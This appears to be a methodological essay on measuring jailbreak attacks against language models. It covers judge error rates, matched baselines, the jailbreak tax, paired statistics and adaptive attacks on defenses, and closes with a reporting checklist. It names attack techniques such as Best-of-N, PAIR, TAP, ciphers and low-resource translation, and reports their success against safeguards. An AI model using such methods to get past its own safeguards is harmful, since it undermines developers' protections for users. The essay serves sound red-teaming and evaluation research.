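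Sometimes a team can't rerun an earlier attack because its developers haven't released the code or the target model is no longer available. The team can still report the published success rate for context, along with the original judge, model version and number of attempts, but it shouldn't present the difference between that rate and its own as an improvement.

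## Score both arms alike and check what the answers are worth

An experiment can use the same prompts, model and number of attempts in both arms and still produce a false result if the judge makes more mistakes on one arm than on the other. Even if the judge correctly identifies every response in which the model complied, some of those responses may be useless to an attacker.

### How a judge can create an effect

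Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the study's definition of harm. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one response per prompt, the attack success rate a study should expect to report is

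expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In this invented example, 10% of responses are harmful with or without the attack, and the judge correctly flags 90% of them in both arms. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless responses to plain requests but 15% of the harmless responses to the attack, because many of the latter are garbled or strange.

| Arm | True success rate | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Reported ASR |
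|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Attack | 10% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The attack seems to double the success rate, but it did nothing.

A judge can also be equally accurate in both arms and still create a difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with two models, but the arithmetic is the same for two arms. In their example, half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

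If each of the judge's error rates is the same in both arms, its errors can't create an effect on average, but they shrink a real one. The expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15%, a true effect of 40 points would be measured as 30 points on average.

False alarms are probably more common under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense text added to a prompt may confuse the target model into giving answers that look compliant but have no real content. In the 2023 study of decoding settings, the judge flagged responses that contained only special markers, such as the one that ends a response, and the researchers had to filter them out. A judge may also miss harmful content in a cipher or an unfamiliar language.

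### False alarms add up

Best-of-K scoring gives the judge K chances to make a mistake on each prompt. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, its errors are independent, and an attack produces 50 harmless responses per prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm on a prompt is 1 − 0.99^50. The study would then report an ASR of about 39.5% without a single real success. The ASR would be lower if the errors tended to fall on the same few prompts.

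Giving the baseline 50 attempts too solves the problem only if the judge's false positive rate is the same in both arms. Plain refusals are easy to recognize, so the baseline's rate might be 0.1% per attempt. Over 50 attempts, that gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive, and the attack would still appear to add almost 35 percentage points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that an automated judge often raised false alarms when scoring attacks on four open models. People labeled 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, rated only 1,437 of them (about 22%) as harmful. The paper prints this share as 78%, apparently by switching two percentages.

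The paper then corrects each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which keeps trying random edits, had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

This correction is too severe for prompts with several flagged responses. If precision is 30%, a prompt with one flagged response has a 30% chance of being a real success, but a prompt with five has an 83% chance if the judge's errors are independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. The correction also leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed, because nobody labeled the unflagged ones. It doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, since Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand.

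### What one benchmark's error rates imply

The judge's errors can matter a lot. For version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Goel and colleagues tested their judge on 921 items with known labels, altered using the benchmark's attack techniques. The judge missed 17.1% of the violations and flagged 29.7% of the safe responses.

Those rates can't also apply to the plain prompts. A judge that flags 29.7% of safe responses, and an even larger share of harmful ones, must flag at least 29.7% of all responses. But it flagged only 20.1% of the responses to plain prompts, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there than on the altered test items.

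Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true success rate:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Under attack, the judge flagged 39.9% of responses. If the error rates from the 921 items apply, the true rate was about 19.2%. The attack's true effect then depends on the judge's false positive rate on plain prompts, which Goel and colleagues don't report. The table assumes that the judge caught the same share of violations in both arms.

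| False positive rate on plain prompts | True unsafe rate, plain prompts | True effect of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.4% | −0.2 points |
| 10% | 13.9% | +5.4 points |
| 15% | 7.5% | +11.7 points |
| 20% | 0.2% | +19.1 points |

The published Resilience Gap of 19.8 points could therefore reflect a true effect of anywhere from zero to about 19 points. These figures are rough because the 921 items may not be typical of the benchmark's responses. They don't show that the attacks failed, but nobody can tell how large the effect was without measuring the judge's errors in both arms. For the part of the benchmark that uses images, Goel and colleagues did the reverse and measured errors only on plain prompts, where the judge missed 5.5% of violations and flagged 9.0% of safe responses.

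Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the text judge isn't accurate enough for a full release. They chose it from five candidates as the best balance, giving more weight to catching violations than to avoiding false alarms. One rejected candidate missed 84.8% of violations and flagged 1.3% of safe responses, while another missed 11.4% and flagged 75.9%. If 19.2% of responses were truly unsafe, the first judge would give an attack success rate of 4% and the second 78%.

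To avoid this uncertainty, a team can have people label a random sample of responses from each arm, including some that the judge didn't flag. The labelers should see the base prompt and the response but not which arm it came from. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack technique.

### How well judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six common judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The first set has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. The second has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and is harder to judge because it leaves out refusals. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so most of the differences among them come from their instructions and procedures.

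The best judge, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Its labels differed from the human labels on 7.7% of the first set and 4.8% of the second, compared with 10.5% and 7.0% for the StrongREJECT judge developed by Souly and colleagues.

The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, disagreed with the human labels on 14.5% of the second set. A judge that labeled every response a failure would have disagreed on 22%, because people labeled only 73 of the 330 responses as successes. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 responses, of which 55 were real successes and 30 were not. The reported ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the 18 successes it missed offset most of the false alarms. In another arm, with a different mix of responses, the errors might not cancel out.

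Even the best of these judges would be unreliable for best-of-K scoring without human checks. JADES wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed responses in the first set as successful. If such errors were independent, it would mark at least one of 50 failed responses to a prompt as successful 95% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four judges did little better than guessing, but it tested them on harder responses. In that study, the HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's, whereas it agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set. The study used only responses that another judge had already flagged, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, which left out the obvious refusals that are easiest to judge. It therefore exaggerates how often judges are wrong overall, but it is a useful warning about the doubtful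 responses that can decide a best-of-K result.

Using several judges helps less than you might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports some requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

Judges also disagree because their developers define success differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies whose criteria range from the absence of a refusal phrase to a breach of OpenAI's or Meta's policy. Huang and colleagues' judge requires a complete answer to the harmful request, and they report that it agreed with people on 97.3% of the same 330 responses. Mu ran that judge with a different underlying model and ranked it below JADES. Huang and colleagues built both the judge and the test set, so the test may favor their definition of success.

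### Answers that comply but don't help

Early jailbreak studies often counted any response without a refusal as a success. One reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of an apparently dangerous answer. Souly and colleagues repeated the request behind that answer in 2024 and got responses that began similarly but contained no usable information.

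Their StrongREJECT judge was an attempt to measure usefulness as well as compliance:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer scores close to zero, as a refusal does.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and seven other judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo higher when people considered them less effective, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one.

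One explanation is that an attack can make the model less capable as well as more willing to answer. The two effects are hard to separate in an ordinary jailbreak test, because a model that refuses the plain request gives no answer to compare in quality with the jailbroken one. To make that comparison without refusals interfering, researchers can use a model without refusal training, as in the test for drift, or give an ordinary model a harmless task with and without the jailbreak.

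Souly and colleagues ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks. In the first, they applied each jailbreak to their 313 harmful prompts and sent the modified prompts to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that produced the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

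Some of that pattern may come from how the experiments counted refusals, which was by searching for stock phrases. An attack that turns every answer into gibberish would rarely produce those phrases, so it would look highly effective at preventing refusals and also score badly on quality. PAIR and some persuasion attacks are exceptions to the pattern, since they still obtained useful answers to harmful requests.

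### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality on questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either by instructing them to or by training them to, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers anyway. The reference was the same model before it learned to refuse. They defined the tax as

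jailbreak tax = (reference accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ reference accuracy

where jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered.

The tax varied enormously, often even between attacks with similar success rates. On school mathematics problems, PAIR cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to answer again, or filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the refusal training itself can't explain the loss.

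Some of the accuracy lost under PAIR may come from PAIR changing the question rather than from the target reasoning less well. But TAP also lowered accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest mathematics problems, even though its rewriter had instructions not to alter the core of the question.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewording mathematics problems to involve crime or weapons. As a baseline, they reworded the problems again to involve equally unusual but harmless subjects, such as unicorns and potions. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the versions about crime or weapons, but the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

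Because the tax excludes refusals, a study should report it with the success rate. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90 of 100 questions, of which only 9 are correct, while another gets answers to 40, of which 36 are correct. The first has the higher success rate, but the second gives the attacker four times as many correct answers.

More recent evidence suggests that the loss of capability from jailbreaking is shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology and science questions. It compared each jailbroken model with the same model without a jailbreak. On average, jailbreaks lowered the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by 33.1%. For Opus 4.6, the strongest, the loss was 7.7% when it had the most time to reason, and only 2% under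 one automated attack. The loss was generally larger on questions that required more reasoning.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from greater capability when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 used ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. A more capable model can decode a cipher, but it can't recover information that a rewriter has removed from the question.

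Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the tax to argue that a model is safe. That is sensible, particularly since attackers can choose the jailbreaks with the smallest tax. But their results don't justify assuming that the tax is always small. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered performance by an average of 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

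### What someone could do without the model

A correct and detailed answer may still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues, for example, chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could publish their results safely.

To measure what a model adds, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, to work with either the internet (76 people) or language models (77 people), and measured whether they completed a core set of biology tasks over 39 sessions. Access to the models made no significant difference.

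The main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks, instead of excluding them, because people might be more likely to give up in one group than in the other. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, which could have hidden a benefit of AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models didn't help. With groups of this size, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can be as large as 16 percentage points, depending on how many people finish. The participants were novices, and experts might benefit more or less. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's much more capable ones.

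The trial measured the value of having a model, not of jailbreaking one. A trial of a jailbreak would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a model whose refusals are intact, and one with the internet and the jailbroken model. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the jailbreak adds, and the difference between the first and last would show the total gain from the jailbroken model. For safety, researchers could use harmless tasks that require similar skills and make the model refuse them, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics.

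## Analyse and report the difference by the norms of causal inference

A team that has chosen a suitable baseline and scored both arms alike can still report a difference that comes from chance, or from decisions it made after seeing some of the results. Medical researchers adopted rules to prevent both problems. Kaur recalls that in early drug approvals, a lack of visible harm in small trials counted as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for adequately sized trials with plans registered in advance. Most of these rules are easier to follow in red teaming than in medicine.

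### Write the plan before seeing the results

The plan starts with the estimand, because a team without one can measure something other than what it describes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied whether the safeguards around a model tend to fail together. A deployed system runs a single prompt past all its safeguards, and a prompt that gets past one may fail against another. If the attacker instead attacks each safeguard separately, writing a new prompt for each, the experiment shows only that some wording of a harmful request gets past each one. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described safeguards that "fail on the same inputs" when the inputs were different.

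The plan should also name the baselines, the number of attempts, the judge and any rule for excluding prompts. The invented attack gained 56, 25, 12 or 8 points, or lost 3, depending on which of the five baselines it was compared with. A team that ran all five could report any of these figures as its headline result, and even an honest team may persuade itself that the most flattering baseline was the natural one. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before the experiment, prevents the team from choosing a baseline to suit the results.

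Researchers can change their analysis plan if the paper reports the change. In their study of jailbreak images, Chen and colleagues decided to average three responses per prompt after seeing results based on one response each. They describe this as a reporting standard, not a preregistered choice. Averaging probably made the results more reliable, but readers can't know whether the team would have switched if the earlier results had looked better.

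An attack should be tuned on different prompts from those used to measure its success rate. Suppose 20 settings of an attack all have a true success rate of 30%, and a team tries each one on the same 100 prompts. If the settings' results vary independently, the best of them will score about 38% or 39% by luck alone. Retested on fresh prompts, it would score around 30%.

### Mix the arms together

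Using the same prompts in every arm prevents one arm from getting easier requests. It doesn't control for the provider updating the model between arms, in which case the effect of the update looks like an effect of the attack.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. On the 147 endpoints that belonged to six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes, or a little over one per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 4% chance of changing between two arms run two weeks apart, or about 8% at the provider with the most frequent changes. The method detects very small changes, so many of the changes it found may not have affected refusals.

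Choosing a fixed model version reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine AI companies they examined offer versioned model names, but only five document a name that stays tied to one snapshot of the model. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. Providers can also change the filters and system prompts around a model without changing its name.

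The best protection is to send the plain and attacked versions of each prompt close together, in random order, so that a model update affects both arms about equally. If an attack takes hundreds of calls per prompt, the team can spread the plain requests over the same period. If both arms share an account, a provider that restricts it over the attack prompts may also start blocking the plain requests, which would lower the baseline and make the attack look more effective. Using separate accounts with identical access avoids this problem.

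A team can also watch for changes in the model during the experiment. Chauvin and colleagues do this by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" and comparing the probabilities of the reply's first token over time. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway reported these probabilities.

### A paired analysis of 200 prompts

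Suppose a team has run 200 prompts in both arms, with these results:

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline succeeds | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Baseline fails | 46 | 98 | 144 |
| Total | 86 | 114 | 200 |

The attack succeeds on 43% of prompts and the baseline on 28%, so the difference is 15 points. It comes entirely from the 62 prompts that had different results in the two arms. Let b be the 46 prompts that worked only under attack, c the 16 that worked only under the baseline, and n the total. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the team repeated the study with new prompts, is

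√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This comes to 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 8 to 22 points.

If the team treated the arms as separate groups of 200 prompts, it would ignore that some prompts are easy in both arms and others are hard in both. The standard error would be 4.7 points, and the interval would run from about 6 to 24. Without pairing, the team would need about 310 prompts per arm to get an interval as narrow as the paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis wherever feasible because it improves precision without requiring more prompts.

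*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defenses against jailbreaks, uses unpaired tests and clearly labels them as such. When two conditions use the same prompts, a paired test would probably detect smaller differences.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 46 and 16. If the attack made no difference overall, each of the 62 prompts would be equally likely to favor either arm, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

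(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

which is 900 ÷ 62, or 14.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 14.5 less than one time in a thousand.

The usual formula for a confidence interval on a single success rate is unreliable when the rate is close to zero, as it often is for plain requests. If none of 100 prompts succeeds, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never complies. The Wilson interval, which *Breaking the Assumptions* uses, would run from 0% to 3.7%.

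None of these intervals accounts for a biased judge or an unrepresentative test set. The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population of harmful requests, but people usually choose such prompts by hand.

### Many responses to the same prompt

If the team draws ten responses per prompt in each arm, it has 2,000 responses per arm but still only 200 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they aren't 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor of

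1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For ten responses and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 2,000 responses then carry about as much information about the success rate as 364 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of about 2.3.

The simplest remedy is to average each prompt's ten results in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and analyze the 200 differences. Related prompts, such as several phrasings or translations of one request, can also form clusters. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times the naive one.

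These mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. In *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares systems for detecting harmful prompts, two differences in jailbreak detection were no longer significant once the test accounted for clustering.

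Extra responses per prompt are still useful. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. After that, new prompts help more than new responses. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under study and can make the results less precise.

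Comparing repeated runs of the same condition shows how much correlation the procedure produces by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack on an unprotected model more than once and found a correlation of 0.62 between the patterns of successes in different runs. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, and none exceeded it by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. Without the repeated runs, correlations of around 0.6 would have looked like evidence that particular safeguards shared a weakness.

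### Many comparisons and small effects

If a team makes 20 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one result significant at the 5% level. Testing several attacks against several baselines on several models quickly produces more than 20 comparisons.

Holm's correction accounts for multiple comparisons by setting a stricter threshold. Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.004 and 0.011 pass, but 0.02 is above its threshold of about 0.017, so only two of the four results below 0.05 remain significant.

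The correction depends on which comparisons the team counts, so the plan should list them. *BELLS-O* reports two differences with p-values of 0.002 that were significant among ten tests, but notes that neither would remain significant after a correction for all 276 possible pairs of systems.

A paper should also state the smallest effect it could reliably detect. This is usually defined as the effect that would produce a significant result 80% of the time, or about 2.8 standard errors. In the 200-prompt example, it is about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point effect with similar data would take more than 900 prompts, and AdvBench has 520.

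This matters most when a study finds no significant difference. Chen and colleagues found that matching the pictures to the request made no significant difference on four models, but their paired tests could reliably detect only effects of about 6 to 10 points or more, so they don't rule out small effects. They estimate that a new study would need 830 prompts to detect a 6-point effect.

To claim that an attack adds nothing, a team needs to show that any effect is too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with equivalence tests, which require a team to define a negligible difference in advance. If any difference within 5 points counts as negligible, an interval from −2 to 3 supports the claim. An interval from −2 to 12 is inconclusive, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

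### Points, ratios and odds

Two attacks can have the same effect by one measure and very different effects by another.

| Measure | From 2% to 12% | From 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | +10 points | +10 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 6 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in failures | 10% | 20% |

The odds are successes divided by failures, and the odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. By either ratio, the attack that starts from 2% looks much stronger, but the attack that starts from 50% eliminates a larger share of its baseline's failures.

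The difference in percentage points is usually the most useful measure, because it shows how many more of the tested requests succeed. Ratios are unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Hughes and colleagues' attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 78% success rate, while only one of 159 plain requests succeeded. The ratio between the two rates is about 124, but one more plain success would have halved it.

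An odds ratio can be calculated in two ways. In the 200-prompt example, it is 1.9 when calculated from the two overall success rates and 2.9 (46 ÷ 16) when calculated from the prompts whose outcome changed. Both are valid, but they describe different quantities, so a paper that reports an odds ratio should state how it was calculated. If the paper gives both success rates, readers can work out their difference, their ratio and the first kind of odds ratio.

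### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A provider can train its model to resist a jailbreak once the method is public, so a careful estimate may soon describe a model that is no longer available. Attackers can likewise adapt to a defense once it is public, and an effect measured against one attacker is a poor guide to what the next will achieve. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard model (a separate model that screens prompts and answers) cut the success rate of an automated attack from 74% to 3%. Against a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget, the guard let 19% through.

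A drug trial also tests a product with a fixed composition, while two papers may use the same name for attacks with different helper models, templates and stopping rules. A team can define the treatment as the entire procedure and publish its settings. If another team swaps the helper model, it is testing a different treatment.

Results may not carry over to other models either. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues used 313 prompts, which is a reasonable sample, but only five models, which is a very small one. A narrow confidence interval on one model does not measure how much the effect varies between models. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a safeguard that slightly reduced attack success on Vicuna 7B did not reduce it on Llama 2 7B, even with identical inputs. Researchers should therefore report each model separately and not present an average over a few convenient models as the effect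 on language models in general.

### Looking for causes and testing one

Some jailbreak papers use the word "causal" in another sense. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the prompts to seven models, making 35,000 attempts. They labeled 37 features of the prompts, such as length and tone, and trained a program to infer which ones directly cause a jailbreak. They used the results to strengthen attacks and to help a filter recognize the intent behind disguised requests.

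This is causal discovery, which searches a body of data for likely causes. A causal evaluation starts with one proposed cause, changes it deliberately and measures what happens. Discovery can suggest features worth testing, but its conclusions depend on strong assumptions, such as that the list includes every important feature. The effects of features that usually appear together in the templates are also hard to separate. Many of the 37 features belong to the template, so the 35,000 attempts provide only 100 different examples of those features, which is the clustering problem again.

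If adding one of these features to a prompt raises the success rate, the new prompt is a better attack. To show that the feature is responsible, researchers would still have to compare the new prompt with one that has an edit of similar size but lacks the feature.

### Lessons from older attacks on machine learning

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer, faced similar problems years earlier. Most of that work was on image classifiers, and new defenses kept failing soon after publication. In response, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) set out a long list of recommendations. Several closely match the norms here, including reporting accuracy without any attack, disclosing all settings and how the team chose them, and comparing attacks example by example.

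Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes to each input and checking that these succeed less often than the designed attack. Unlike random edits in jailbreak research, these changes are meant to help establish whether a defense is really strong. If random noise succeeds on an input where the designed attack fails, the attack is too weak to test the defense.

Their central recommendation is to test a defense with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defense works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed such attacks for 13 defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) did the same for 12 defenses of language models and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. A weak attack makes a defense look better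 than it is, just as a weak baseline does for an attack. In both cases, researchers have little incentive to strengthen the comparison that their own method is meant to beat.

The clearest precedent for baselines comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers that did not use the model at all, and these beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets they examined. The table shows the share of training items that each method identified at a fixed rate of false alarms.

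| Dataset | False alarms allowed | Best published attack | Classifier that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, consecutive months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The datasets made this possible. WikiMIA, for example, took its training items from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its other items from pages about events from 2023 onward, so the vocabulary revealed which items were which. The margin on the arXiv dataset is tiny, but random guessing would identify only 1% of training items there. If a method that ignores the model can do better than that, an attack's score isn't good evidence that the attack extracted anything from the model.

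Das and colleagues show only that these datasets can't be used to tell whether the published attacks learn anything from the models. They recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random into training and test sets. Randomization removes differences between the groups that later filtering often leaves in place.

### The case against stricter norms

Cost is a fairly weak objection to adding an arm of plain requests, though small teams may be unable to afford other extra arms. Best-of-N's 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost about $9 in total, and a matched baseline would cost about the same. Pairing reduces the number of prompts a team needs, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) performs Holm's correction, adjusts for clustering and calculates sample sizes.

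Labor is a more serious burden. Carlini and colleagues mention a review of image defenses in which rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. Checking samples of responses from each arm by hand is also slow. It makes sense to require these steps only when the claim depends on them. A paper should rerun the strongest earlier attacks if it claims to beat every one, but it doesn't have to if it claims only to beat persistence.

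Outside researchers also face legal uncertainty. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking, or prohibit competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. Larger experiments could increase researchers' legal risk. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, which would help more than relaxing the standards of evidence.

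Stricter norms shouldn't delay warnings about dangerous weaknesses, because a real harmful output is enough to justify telling the developer the same day. The team needs the baseline before it publishes a claim about how well the technique works or why. Sending the plain request a few times takes minutes and may help the developer decide what to fix.

The strongest objection is that rigorous methods can create false confidence. A reader may take a small or nonsignificant difference between arms to mean that the model is safe, when both arms may have high success rates or the study may have been too small. Reporting both rates and the smallest detectable effect makes this mistake less likely but can't make up for a lack of data on rare harms. Kaur, who works at a security company, calculates that 458 harmless results in a row would be strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful output is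 0.5% and not 1%, shifting the odds tenfold. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 harmless results wouldn't double the equivalent odds, so developers need evidence other than a larger benchmark of the same type.

Checklists can also create false confidence. Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow theirs blindly, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the best defenses at the time did not. The same caution applies to checklists for attacks and their baselines.

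### A reporting checklist

Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating differences between attacks as merely descriptive unless the paper describes its test set and how much results vary across complete runs. A paper that compares an attack with a baseline should report:

- **Claim:** what the team wants to show, and the estimand that tests it, including the number of attempts in each arm.
- **Baselines:** every comparison the team ran, when it chose them, and any later change to the plan. An attack with repeated attempts needs an equal number of plain requests.
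- **Prompts:** where they came from, which ones the team removed and why, and which ones it used only for tuning.
- **Target:** the exact model version, system prompt, filters and decoding settings, with the dates and order of the requests.
- **Effort:** target calls, helper models and tuning for each attack, including the rivals.
- **Judge:** its version and instructions, its error rates in each arm, and whether the same judge also guided the attack.
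- **Results:** the four paired counts and both success rates for each model, and the difference with an interval that accounts for pairing and clustering.
- **Limits:** the number of comparisons, the correction for them, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.
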